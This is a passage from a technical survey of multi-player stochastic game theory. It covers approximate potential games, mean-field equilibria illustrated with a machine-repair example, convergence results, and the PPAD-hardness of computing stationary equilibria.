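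Guo and colleagues calculate bounds on α for two kinds of game. In the first, players share a common stage payoff, but each also has a private term of at most κ in absolute value. They prove that α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)². A simpler argument gives a smaller bound. If the discounted common payoff serves as Φ, each player's payoff differs from it by at most κ/(1 − γ), so α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 3/4, the second bound is 0.8 and the first is 3.2.

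The second kind is a congestion game, in which N players choose among shared resources such as roads, and the next state depends on how heavily they use each one. The bound on α is proportional to 1/N, but each player's payoff shrinks at the same rate as N grows, because each player accounts for only 1/N of total demand in this model. Even Φ = 0 therefore has an error proportional to 1/N. The bound is informative mainly when the transitions respond only weakly to use.

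Guo, Li and Zhang (2024), in *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games*, extend the approach to general dynamic games and estimate α from derivatives. A smooth game whose players each choose a number has an exact potential if and only if

∂²Vᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ = ∂²Vⱼ/∂aⱼ∂aᵢ for all players i and j.

A game has a potential only if player j's action changes player i's incentives exactly as much as player i's action changes player j's. If these effects differ, integrating each player's incentives along a straight line from a fixed profile gives an approximate potential, whose error is bounded by the size of the difference.

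For example, suppose two players choose numbers a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1, with payoffs 3a₁a₂ and 2a₁a₂. The mixed second derivatives are 3 and 2, and starting from (0, 0) the formula gives Φ = 2.5a₁a₂. Its error is at most 0.5, while the general theorem guarantees only a bound of 4. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Hao and Shi, 2026) states a sharper version of the theorem, which gives a bound of 1 here.

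For games in continuous time, Guo and colleagues find that α is proportional to 1/N in a class of games where players affect one another only through population averages, even if the players differ. *BSDE Approach for α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games*, which appeared in 2025, takes up the same framework using backward stochastic differential equations, which start from a condition at the end of the game. *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (2026) constructs approximate potentials whose minimisation is a finite-dimensional control problem. (When players minimise costs instead of maximising payoffs, one looks for a minimum of Φ.)

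Optimising an approximate potential over closed-loop strategies is still difficult. Hao and Shi note that the (α + ε) guarantee also holds for closed-loop profiles, but their potential depends on both the state and how the state would respond to small changes in the players' policies. The best controls then also depend on both, so they aren't closed-loop strategies based on the original state alone. Hao and Shi solve the open-loop problem instead.

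An open-loop solution can still approximate closed-loop behaviour when players affect each other very little. Cohen and Jian (2026) study games with N players who have separate states and interact only through their costs, in *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games*. They compare each game with a reference game in which open-loop and closed-loop equilibria lead to identical behaviour. If the costs differ from those of the reference game by an amount proportional to 1/N², the mean squared gap between open-loop and closed-loop behaviour is at most proportional to 1/N.

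Guo and colleagues study how players can learn closed-loop strategies directly in finite discounted games. They bound the largest gain any player could get by deviating, averaged over T rounds of learning. As T grows, one of their bounds levels off at a multiple of √α, which is much larger than α when α is small.

Etesami's players know less, since each observes the state and its own realised costs but not the other players' actions or policies. If they hold their policies fixed while collecting data, the time-dependent part of the bound shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as long. If they update after every observation, it shrinks roughly as T^(−2/15), and halving it takes about 180 times as long. When the potential is the discounted value of some stage payoff, the approximation adds only α to the bound. Other errors remain however long the players learn, including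 one that depends on how strongly a single player's action affects the transitions.

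## Equilibria among very large numbers of players

When a game has thousands of players, each usually has little effect on the others. A player can then respond to the population as a whole instead of to each opponent. This is an approximation, but exact closed-loop strategies quickly become too large to write down as the number of players grows.

### Why exact strategies become unmanageable

Suppose each of N players has a private state, such as the condition of its own machine, with k possible values. The game's state lists every private state, so there are kᴺ joint states, and a stationary strategy specifies a mixed action for each. With k = 10 and N = 100, a single player's strategy specifies 10¹⁰⁰ mixed actions.

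If the players are interchangeable, a player only needs to know its own state and how many of the others are in each state. With ten private states and 100 players, a strategy must still cover about 39 trillion cases. In *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010) also find it hard to believe that real firms track every competitor so closely, even if such a strategy could be computed.

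### The mean-field approximation

If chance affects each player independently, the ups and downs of a large population largely cancel out. The share of players in each state is then almost predictable, even though no individual's state is. Mean-field game theory, which Huang, Malhamé and Caines developed independently of Lasry and Lions, treats these shares as exactly predictable. It finds an equilibrium as follows:

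1. Guess the shares μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, where μₜ(s) is the share of players in private state s at stage t.
2. Take these shares as given and solve one player's decision problem, with stage payoffs r(s, a, μₜ) and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a, μₜ). Call the solution π.
3. Suppose everyone uses π, and calculate the shares that result: μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ μₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, μₜ).
4. If these are the shares guessed at the start, π and the shares form a mean-field equilibrium.

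For example, suppose each of many firms owns a machine that is either working or broken. A working machine earns 3.5 times the fraction of firms whose machines are broken, because fewer competitors mean higher prices. It breaks by the next stage with probability 1/4. A firm with a broken machine earns nothing, but it can pay 3 to have the machine working at the next stage. The discount factor γ is 3/4.

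If half the machines work at every stage, a working machine earns 1.75 per stage. If a broken machine is worth 0, the value V of a working one satisfies V = 1.75 + (3/4)(3/4)V, so V = 4. Repairing costs 3 and yields (3/4) × 4 = 3, so the owner of a broken machine is indifferent, and a broken machine is indeed worth 0. Half the machines keep working if each firm with a broken machine repairs it with probability 1/4, because repairs then offset the quarter of working machines that break.

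### Shares that move and shares that stay constant

In this equilibrium, the shares stay at their long-run level. If play starts elsewhere, for example with all machines working, the shares change over time and the strategy has to depend on the stage number.

| Stage | Share of machines working | Earnings of a working machine | Probability of repairing a broken one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | none are broken |
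| 2 | 75% | 0.88 | 0 |
| 3 | 56.25% | 1.53 | 0.18 |
| 4 and later | 50% | 1.75 | 0.25 |

At stage 2, so many machines still work that repairing isn't worth 3. If all firms instead followed the long-run rule from the start, the share of working machines would fall more slowly, and a firm that repaired its machine at stage 2 would lose about 0.46. The long-run calculation also overstates the value of a working machine at stage 1, giving 4 when the value along the path in the table is about 1.7.

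An equilibrium with constant shares is simpler to compute because the player's decision problem is the same at every stage. It suits an industry that has been running for a long time. An equilibrium with changing shares can also describe how a new industry stabilizes or how an old one recovers from a shock.

### Mean-field equilibrium in discounted games

Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, study discrete-time games in which the share of players in each state can change over time. Players minimise discounted costs, which depend on their own state and action and on the distribution of everyone's states. Their starting states are drawn independently from one distribution. The main assumptions are that action sets are compact, costs and transitions are continuous, and costs don't grow too fast from stage to stage. Under these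 assumptions, a mean-field equilibrium exists.

The theorem also covers private states that vary continuously, although ordinary stochastic games with such states may have no stationary equilibrium. It allows a player's current state and action to fully determine its next state. The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to sequences of joint distributions of states and actions. If two actions are optimal for a player, any mixture of them is optimal too, and the mixture affects others only through the distribution of states. The proof therefore avoids the lack of convexity that obstructs such fixed-point arguments in games with a few players.

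The mean-field strategy is an exact equilibrium strategy only for an infinite population. With N players, the actual shares fluctuate around the predicted ones. Saldi and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there is a number N(ε) such that, with at least N(ε) players, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. This result needs two further conditions:

- A small change in the population's distribution must change a player's transition probabilities by a uniformly small amount.
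- The mean-field strategy must be continuous in the player's own state. This is automatic with finitely many states, but otherwise one has to check it for the equilibrium in question.

The theorem doesn't specify how large N(ε) is. It also covers only deviations that depend on the stage and the player's own current state, so it doesn't apply to a player who watches the others.

In the machine example, suppose 100 firms follow the long-run rule and each machine is equally likely to be working at the start. A firm that looks only at its own machine can gain at most about 0.02 by deviating, because the remaining error comes from the firm's own effect on the price. A firm that also counts its competitors' working machines could gain up to about 0.15 on average by repairing when few of them work and waiting when many do. With 10,000 firms, the second bound falls to about 0.013, since random fluctuations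 in the shares shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

The players don't need to randomise either. If five eighths of the firms always repair and three eighths never do, half of all machines work in the long run, and no firm in the infinite population would gain by switching groups. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) proves more generally that, in discounted games, if each deterministic strategy has the right share of players to within 1/N, the profile is a weak form of ε-equilibrium for large enough N.

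### Long-run equilibrium and market structure

Adlakha and colleagues study the case in which the shares stay constant. They call the solution a stationary equilibrium, but we call it a long-run equilibrium to distinguish it from a stationary equilibrium of an ordinary stochastic game. It consists of a strategy and a distribution f of private states. The strategy is optimal when the distribution is always f, and the distribution remains f when everyone uses the strategy.

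A player using such a strategy is "oblivious", since it ignores the others' current states. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, by contrast, players respond to the current distribution. Adlakha and colleagues link the two concepts by giving conditions under which the gain from the best deviation tends to zero as the number of players grows, even if the deviating player can track the whole distribution. This convergence holds with probability one when the other players' starting states are independent draws from f.

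In this model, private states can be arbitrarily large whole numbers, which creates a difficulty that finite models don't have. Firms may want to keep growing without limit, in which case no long-run distribution exists. Even if one exists, a few giant firms may matter so much that rivals can't sensibly ignore them. The theorem therefore requires light tails, meaning that very large states are rare enough for no single firm to dominate. Earlier work assumed light tails in the equilibrium itself, but Adlakha and colleagues derive them from conditions on payoffs and transitions.

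In economic terms, these conditions require decreasing returns to size. In one of the paper's examples, firms invest to improve the quality x of their products, and a firm's revenue is proportional to (x + 1)^θ divided by the average of this quantity over all firms. Suppose 999 firms have quality 0 and one has quality 999. With θ = 1/2, the leader earns about 3 per cent of all revenue. With θ = 2, it earns 99.9 per cent, so it makes no sense to treat it as just one of many small firms.

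The method therefore works best for industries that stay fragmented. Adlakha and colleagues prove only that their conditions are sufficient, but they suggest that with increasing returns to size, a long-run equilibrium may be a poor approximation or may not exist.

### Do finite-player equilibria approach a mean-field equilibrium?

These results show that a mean-field equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium with many players, but not that it resembles any exact equilibrium. Suppose each of N players either joins a network or stays out. A player who joins gets a payoff equal to the share of players who join, including themselves, and a player who stays out gets 0. In an infinite population, everyone staying out is an equilibrium, because the share is still 0 if one player joins. With N players, a lone member gets 1/N, so joining is always strictly better and everyone joins in the only exact equilibrium.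 Everyone staying out is a 1/N-equilibrium, but each player gets 0 in it, compared with 1 in the exact equilibrium.

Lacker (2020), in *On the Convergence of Closed-Loop Nash Equilibria to the Mean Field Game*, studies closed-loop equilibria as the number of players, N, grows. The games run in continuous time up to a fixed date. Independent random shocks constantly move each player's state, and players respond to the states of all the others. The payoffs and the drift of the states are bounded and continuous, and a convexity condition holds. Lacker proves that for any sequence of ε-equilibria in which ε tends to zero as N grows, the population's distribution approaches the set of weak mean-field equilibria.

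In a weak mean-field equilibrium, the distribution may be random even though no outside shock affects everyone. Suppose that players want to follow the crowd. Small random events early on may decide whether the crowd goes left or right, and their effect can persist in the limit of infinitely many players. Each player's strategy may then depend on how the distribution has moved so far.

The main obstacle in the proof is that one player can have a large effect on many others. If everybody copies player 1, player 1's choices move the whole population, however large it is. But only a few players can have this much influence at once, because each player's total response to the others is limited. Lacker shows that the average player's influence therefore vanishes as the number of players grows.

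The theorem also covers strategies that depend on the entire history of all players' states. Threats against individual players therefore can't keep a large population away from the mean-field outcomes in this model, unlike in the folk theorem for a few patient players.

If the weak mean-field equilibrium is unique, all these sequences must converge to it. Lacker proves uniqueness when, among other conditions, crowding makes a state less attractive and the population doesn't affect how an individual's state moves. The machine example has both features, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because its time is discrete and its horizon is infinite.

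When there are several mean-field equilibria, it is harder to say which ones large finite games approach. Under a further smoothness condition, every mean-field equilibrium with a predictable distribution is the limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria. The network example shows why the result needs approximate equilibria. Lacker also cites a model with two private states and up to three mean-field equilibria, where the exact equilibria of the finite games approach only one of them. In another model, the limit is a lottery over two mean-field equilibria that excludes a third. Every weak mean-field equilibrium is known to be a limit of approximate open-loop equilibria, but whether the same is true for closed-loop equilibria remains open.

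*Mean-field approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* gives a sharper prediction for games with two actions, where each action becomes more attractive as more people choose it. If players are patient and observe a large population with very little noise, only one equilibrium remains, in which everyone chooses the risk-dominant action, the one that is safer when a player is unsure what others will do. In the earlier game with actions A and B, the risk-dominant action is B, although both players would get more if both chose A.

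### When reactions to one player become negligible

Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria differ because closed-loop players react to deviations. If one firm among N repairs an extra machine, the share of working machines rises by 1/N. The other firms might each become slightly less likely to repair, and together they might change the share by another small multiple of 1/N. When N is large, these changes have a tiny effect on the first firm's earnings, so it can plan almost as if nobody reacted.

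The fish war is an exception, because the difference grows with the number of countries. When one country saves fish, the others' reaction is small relative to the whole stock but large relative to what that country hoped to gain.

Fudenberg and Levine found that small players aren't always negligible, even without a shared stock. Their counterexample is a two-stage game with a continuum of players in which everyone can observe individual past actions. To see how this can happen, suppose that at the first stage each player can pay 1 towards a public project from which it gains almost nothing itself. At the second stage, the players all choose a meeting place. Each gets 3 if they all choose the good one, 1 if they all choose the bad one and 0 otherwise. With fixed plans, nobody contributes. With closed-loop strategies that remember the first stage, everyone can contribute under the threat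 that all will go to the bad place if anyone fails to pay. With γ = 3/4, a player who saves 1 by not paying loses (3/4) × 2 = 1.5 later. This works for any number of players, because a single deviation can still make everyone switch to the bad place.

When observations are noisy, the threat of punishment may no longer sustain contributions. Suppose the players observe only the share who contributed, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one percentage point. Among a million players, a single missing payment shifts the signal by a ten-thousandth of that standard deviation. Whatever signals trigger the punishment, the missing payment raises its probability by no more than about 0.00004. The expected loss from withholding a payment is at most 0.00006, which is too small to induce anyone to contribute.

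If players observe only the state of the game, and no individual in a continuum can change anyone else's state, the other players see no change when one player deviates. They therefore cannot react, and open-loop and closed-loop equilibria lead to the same behaviour. For finite populations, Cohen and Jian give an explicit bound, using the reference game mentioned in the previous section. In that game, each player controls only its own state, and the costs contain no products of different players' states. Each player's best strategy therefore depends only on its own state, so players do not react to one another and open-loop and closed-loop behaviour coincide.

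Let ε be the largest difference between a player's cost matrix in the actual game and in the reference game. (Here ε measures interaction and has nothing to do with ε-equilibria.) For large N, when the interactions are weak enough, the mean squared gap between open-loop and closed-loop behaviour is at most

K N³ε²,

where K doesn't depend on N but may depend on the length of the game. With ε proportional to 1/N², this gives the 1/N bound mentioned earlier. If ε shrinks only as N^(−3/2), the bound stays constant, so it no longer shows that the gap disappears.

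This is a strong requirement. Suppose each player's cost includes the squared distance between its own state and the population average, as in a standard mean-field model. Each product of the player's state with another's then has a coefficient of order 1/N, but there are N − 1 such products, and together they make ε about 1/√N. N³ε² then grows like N², so the theorem gives no useful bound in this case, although the gap may still be small. Cohen and Jian note that Cirant, Jackson and Redaelli obtained estimates for a broader class of games that don't deteriorate as N grows, but that analysis assumes that the equilibria exist. The N³ε² bound has the advantage of allowing all the players to be different.

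Lacker likewise finds that open-loop and closed-loop equilibria have the same kind of limit in games with sufficiently continuous interactions. The paper mentions an exception in which players' effects on one another become extreme at close range and the two kinds of equilibrium have different limits.

### Dominant players, unlike players and shared shocks

The approximation fails when one player is dominant, such as a large bank among many small ones, because that player's fluctuations don't average out. One remedy is to model the large player separately. Each small player's strategy then depends on the large player's state as well as its own, and the large player takes into account how the population responds to it.

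Differences between ordinary players are easier to handle. Adlakha and colleagues include a player's type in its private state. If some firms in the machine example have cheap repairs and others have expensive ones, we solve one decision problem for each type and add up the resulting shares. Dependence on particular players is harder to handle. A shop with three neighbouring competitors depends on those three, however many shops there are in the country.

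The standard theorems bound the gain from deviating only when it is averaged over starting states, so a few players with extreme starting states might still gain a lot. In *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, Djete and Touzi (2026) prove that under a strong smoothness condition the possible gain is small from every starting state. Under a weaker condition, their bound covers all players whose starting states lie within a range that widens as the population grows.

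Shared shocks are more serious, because adding players doesn't average them out. Suppose a rare storm destroys half of the working machines, leaving a quarter of all machines working. For the share to return to one half by the next stage, firms with broken machines must repair them with probability 5/12 instead of 1/4. Firms therefore have to respond to the current share, which they can't do with an oblivious strategy. Adlakha and colleagues exclude such shocks by assuming that chance affects each player separately.

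Mean-field models can include shared shocks by letting the distribution depend on them, but this makes the decision problem larger. *Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026) does this for games with linear transitions and quadratic costs over a fixed period. With N players, the mean-field strategies form an ε-equilibrium with ε at most proportional to 1/√N, the same rate as in many models without shared shocks.

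### How many players a long game needs

A rate of 1/√N sounds reassuring, but the constant in front of it can grow very quickly with the length of the game. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, calculate how quickly. What matters is whether play dampens or amplifies a random imbalance in the population. Let L be a number such that a difference between two distributions grows by a factor of at most L in one stage when everyone follows the same strategy. In a game with H stages, a player's gain from deviating from the mean-field strategy is at most proportional to

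H²(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)/√N.

In the machine example, an imbalance halves at every stage under the long-run rule. But if L is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with H.

Yardim and colleagues show that this exponential growth can occur, using a game with six private states and two actions. In the mean-field equilibrium, the population always divides evenly between a left and a right side. In a finite population, chance makes one side slightly larger, typically by about 1/√N, and the transitions favour the larger side. The expected imbalance grows about fivefold every two stages until almost everyone is on the same side. With 10,000 players, an imbalance of 1 per cent grows to about 5 per cent after two stages and 25 per cent after four. With a million players, reaching the same imbalance takes only about three more stages.

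Once the players have gathered on one side, a player can gain an amount proportional to the number of remaining stages by deviating from the mean-field strategy. To prevent this, the number of players N must be at least proportional to 2ᴴ, where H is the number of stages. For 50 stages, 2ᴴ is about 10¹⁵.

Discounting makes distant stages matter less, but patient players face the same problem. If no strategy amplifies imbalances, the gain from deviating is at most proportional to 1/((1 − γ)³√N), so quadrupling the number of players halves this bound. Without that condition, for γ above about 0.71, the worst-case gain shrinks no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)). The table shows the number of players these bounds imply.

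| Discount factor γ | Increase in N needed to halve the worst-case lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.3 times |
| 0.90 | 96 times |
| 0.95 | 12,000 times |
| 0.99 | 6 × 10²⁰ times |

The 2026 results, both those of Djete and Touzi and those on shared shocks, don't remove this difficulty, since they concern games of a fixed length. Because the six-state game is a counterexample, any general theorem that removed the difficulty would have to restrict how strongly players respond to the population. Many applied models satisfy such a restriction. If the population affects only payoffs, as in the machine example, and each player's transitions depend only on its own state and action, imbalances never grow.

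The finite game can have a simple approximate equilibrium even when the mean-field strategy fails. Yardim and colleagues point out that in the undiscounted six-state game, a different strategy, which uses the same rule at every stage, works well over a long horizon. If everyone adopts it, a player's gain per stage from deviating is at most proportional to log N divided by H.

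## How hard equilibria are to compute

Even when a game is small enough to write down in full, finding an equilibrium may take too long. Trying every profile is impractical because a player with two actions in each of 50 states has about 10¹⁵ deterministic stationary strategies. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of the game's description, for example proportional to the square or cube of that length. Nobody knows a fast method for finding stationary equilibria in general, and there is strong evidence that none exists.

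### The class PPAD

The evidence comes from a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced. Each of these problems must have a solution because a path has to end somewhere. The basic one, End of the Line, concerns a network of 2ⁿ points. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the network consists of paths, loops and isolated points. It is too large to list, but a short program gives the points before and after any given point. We know one point where a path starts. That path can't run back into itself, so it must end, and the task is to find a point, other than the known start, where a path starts or ends.

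Following the path always works, but it can have almost 2ⁿ steps. With n = 100 and a billion steps per second, that could take 40 trillion years. A fast method would need a way to skip most of the steps.

Fixed-point theorems lead to paths of this kind. For example, a continuous map sends a triangle to itself, and the triangle's corners are numbered 1, 2 and 3. We cut the triangle into tiny triangles and label each of their corners with the number of a main corner that the map moves it away from. A side of a tiny triangle is a door if its ends have labels 1 and 2. A tiny triangle with all three labels has one door, and every other has two or none. Someone who enters the large triangle through a door can therefore keep walking through doors until they either leave it or reach a tiny triangle with all three labels, where the walk ends. The outer boundary has an odd number of doors, so at least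 one walk ends inside. The corners of that last tiny triangle are close together but move away from three different main corners, so the map hardly moves them, which makes them approximate fixed points.

A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete. This helps explain an observation in Farina's lecture notes *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that every known proof that equilibria exist in general games relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

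PPAD-hardness is evidence that a problem has no fast method, but it isn't a proof. *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026) points out that a fast method for Nash equilibria would also compute Brouwer fixed points, and no one has found a fast way to do that despite decades of trying. A proof that no fast method exists would settle the P versus NP question, because anyone can check a proposed solution to a PPAD problem quickly, so all these problems would have fast methods if P equalled NP. That question was still open in early December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

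AI systems had solved many other problems in the theory of computing that autumn. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none of them brings P versus NP closer to an answer. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a standard type of logic puzzle. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also from Computational Complexity, describes the new algorithm, which is faster than the conjecture allowed but has a running time that still grows faster than any polynomial. Researchers on equilibrium computation still treat PPAD-completeness as a sign of difficulty, as in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), from November.

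### Approximate stationary equilibria

Exact equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, so the usual task is to find an ε-equilibrium for a given ε. A stochastic game with one state and γ = 0 is a one-shot game, so the task is PPAD-hard. It was less clear whether stochastic games are harder than one-shot games. Treating each deterministic stationary strategy as an action in a one-shot game doesn't settle this, because the payoff table would be exponentially large.

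Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that the task belongs to PPAD and is therefore PPAD-complete. They use a map like Nash's, which raises the probability of actions that would bring a player a gain. The main step is to bound how much the map can stretch the distance between two profiles. With n players, S states, at most A actions per player and payoffs between 0 and R, the bound is

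9nS²A²R/(1 − γ)².

For the keep-or-send game this is 13,824, so the map takes two profiles whose probabilities differ by at most a millionth to profiles that differ by at most 0.014. A fine enough grid therefore contains an approximate fixed point, which is an approximate equilibrium. The grid has exponentially many points, but a short program can describe it, as End of the Line requires.

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved membership in PPAD, using a different property. A player's payoff can be far from concave in its whole strategy, and games with such payoffs generally belong to a class that researchers suspect is harder than PPAD. But if a player changes its behaviour in only one state, its payoff moves steadily in one direction. In the keep-or-send game, suppose player 2 always keeps and player 1 sends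 with probability p. From state 1, player 1 gets

(1 + 8p)/(0.25 + 0.75p),

which rises all the way from 4 at p = 0 to 9 at p = 1.

Membership in PPAD also limits how hard the task can be. Deng and colleagues conclude that the task is very unlikely to be NP-hard, because that would imply that NP equals co-NP, which few researchers expect. Questions whose answer can be "no" are often harder. For instance, deciding whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium in pure strategies is PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE contains all of NP.

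### When only one player moves in each state

Turn-based games look much easier. With a single state, each player who has a choice picks its best action. With a fixed number of stages, one can work backwards from the last move, choosing the best action for the player who moves at each stage. Jin and colleagues extend this to discounted games by solving a game with enough stages that any later ones would hardly matter. This works provided that strategies may depend on the stage number and γ isn't too close to 1.

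Stationary equilibria of turn-based games are nevertheless PPAD-hard to find, even approximately. Jin and colleagues proved this for games with many players, each of whom controls one state and receives non-zero payoffs in at most four states. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved it for two players in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022). A stationary strategy uses the same rule at every visit to a state, so there is no last stage to work backwards from. The players' best choices can depend on each other in a loop, as in the keep-or-send game.

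Hansen and Nie give a simpler proof, which shows how such loops can encode a computation. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem where the task is to assign 0, 1 or "undecided" to each node of a circuit so that every gate's constraint holds. The circuit may contain loops, so one can't simply calculate the values in order.

The game has one state for each node, where a player chooses 0 or 1. The node has value 0 if the player chooses 1 with a probability below about 0.05, has value 1 if that probability is above about 0.93, and is undecided otherwise.

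A NOT gate, for example, must output 1 when its input is 0, and 0 when its input is 1. Suppose player 1 controls the output state and player 2 controls the input state. If player 1 chooses 1, it gets a fixed payoff of 0.6 at the next stage and the game effectively ends. If it chooses 0, play moves to the input state, where player 1 gets a payoff of 1 if player 2 chooses 1, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1/2 and payoffs multiplied by 1 − γ as before, the fixed payoff is worth 0.15. Moving to the input state is worth at least 0.23 if the input is 1 and at most 0.10 if the input is 0, whatever happens later. In equilibrium, player 1 therefore chooses the opposite of the input.

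OR gates work similarly, with a random move to one of two input states. A third type of gate, PURIFY, copies its input to two outputs with different thresholds, so at least one output is always decided. Without PURIFY gates, leaving every node undecided would be a solution.

The proof works for any ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It applies even if the two players strictly alternate and never have more than two actions. Daskalakis and colleagues had shown only that some such threshold for ε exists. But the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method for finding 0.01-equilibria, which would be accurate enough for many purposes. Hansen and Nie call for a better bound.

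For two-player one-shot games, fast methods are still far from such accuracy. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reached an ε of about 0.31, below the previous barrier of 1/3.

Equilibria are easy to compute in some turn-based games. Jin and colleagues give a fast method for games in which each player controls one state and receives payoffs only there, and all payoffs have the same sign. These games become potential games after a suitable rescaling of payoffs. They have a deterministic equilibrium, and players approach one by repeatedly switching to better replies.

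### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Since Nash equilibria are hard to compute, one could settle for a weaker concept. Coarse correlated equilibrium is another name for the weak correlated equilibrium of Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, in which players must accept or reject a lottery μ over action profiles before it takes place. In a one-shot game, nobody gains by rejecting it if

Σₐ μ(a) [ uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0 for every player i and every action bᵢ.

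Every Nash equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium satisfies these inequalities. They are linear in the probabilities μ(a), so linear programming finds a solution quickly.

In a stochastic game, a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium assigns each state a probability distribution over the players' joint actions. No player can gain by switching at the start to a strategy of its own while the others keep drawing their actions from these distributions.

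This weaker concept is no easier to compute in turn-based games. Only one player acts in each state, so there is nothing to correlate, and a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is already a Nash equilibrium. The hardness results for stationary Nash equilibria therefore apply to it too. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find if no player may gain much by deviating from any starting state. If the requirement applies only to the average over starting states, their proof depends on the unproved "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which is roughly that satisfying even most of the gates in a circuit is PPAD-hard.

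Computing a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy if it need not be stationary, because the values at each stage then depend only on later stages and one can again work backwards. The calculation covers H stages, where H is about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ), or 19 for γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.01. What players do after stage H makes little difference. Starting at the last stage, one finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game in each state, uses its payoffs as the continuation values for the stage before, and repeats. With two states and 19 stages, this takes 38 small linear programs.

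The table shows which equilibria one can find quickly, for small ε and a fixed γ.

| Approximate equilibrium | Simultaneous moves | Turn-based |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, stationary | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Nash, may depend on the stage | PPAD-hard | Fast |
| Coarse correlated, stationary | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Coarse correlated, may depend on the stage | Fast | Fast |

### Exact equilibria with two, three and four players

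How hard it is to find an exact stationary equilibrium of a turn-based game depends on the number of players. Hansen and Nie prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players. They first search for the players' values, then work out the probabilities of their actions.

In the keep-or-send game, for example, player 1 is indifferent in state 1, so player 2's value there could be anything from 4 to 6, depending on how often player 1 sends. Once we know this value is 16/3, we can work out that player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

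In general, the player who moves gets the value of its best action, and the other player's value can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest values that the mover's best actions give it. One can express these conditions using only comparisons, additions and multiplication by constants. This places the problem in PPAD. It also means that if all the numbers defining the game are rational, some stationary equilibrium has only rational probabilities.

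In principle, Lemke's algorithm, a path-following method, could therefore compute an exact equilibrium. The algorithm might work well in practice, but the closely related Lemke–Howson algorithm for one-shot games takes exponential time in the worst case.

With three players, the mover's probabilities must give two other players the right values at once, so separate ranges for those values are no longer enough. Hansen and Nie construct a family of three-player games in which this leads to irrational probabilities. The players take turns in a circle, with γ = 1/2, and each either passes or stops the game. In one of these games, a player who stops gets 1, the next player gets −680/7 and the one after that gets 466/7, so each player wants the next player to stop but not the one after.

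The game has only one stationary equilibrium, in which everyone passes with the same probability x. A player who stops gets 1. Passing must be worth the same, so

1 = (233/7)(1 − x) − (170/7)x(1 − x) + x²/8.

The first two terms are the discounted payoffs if the next player or the one after stops, and the last is the value of getting another turn. The only solution between 0 and 1 is the irrational number x = (1612 − 252√2)/1367, or about 0.919, so no algorithm that outputs fractions can give this equilibrium exactly.

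Adding a fourth player makes computing an exact equilibrium at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at most t for given whole numbers. Such sums can be very close to a whole number, as with √5 + √6 + √11 ≈ 8.002, and longer sums may require far more digits to compare with t. When Hansen and Nie published their proof of this hardness result in 2025, nobody knew a polynomial-time method for the square-root sum problem.

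The reduction uses one three-player game for each aᵢ, with an equilibrium that involves √aᵢ. A fourth player chooses between a fixed payoff and a random draw of one of these games. The payoffs and probabilities are set so that the draw is better exactly when the sum of the √aᵢ exceeds t, so the fourth player's choice in an exact equilibrium shows whether it does.

These results concern exact equilibria. Finding an ε-equilibrium is still in PPAD for any number of players, but an ε-equilibrium may not be close to any exact one.

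### Value iteration and cyclic equilibria

The best-known way to solve stochastic games is value iteration, which repeatedly updates continuation values, as described earlier. It converges with a single player and in two-player zero-sum games, but not in the keep-or-send game.

Zinkevich and colleagues identify a deeper problem with value iteration. Existing versions derive the players' strategies from action values, the payoffs Qᵢ(s, a) that players would get from taking the actions a once in state s and then following the equilibrium. But two games can have the same action values and different equilibria. The table compares the original game with a version in which two of player 1's payoffs are higher by 0.25.

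| | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's payoff for sending in state 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player 1's payoff when player 2 keeps in state 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
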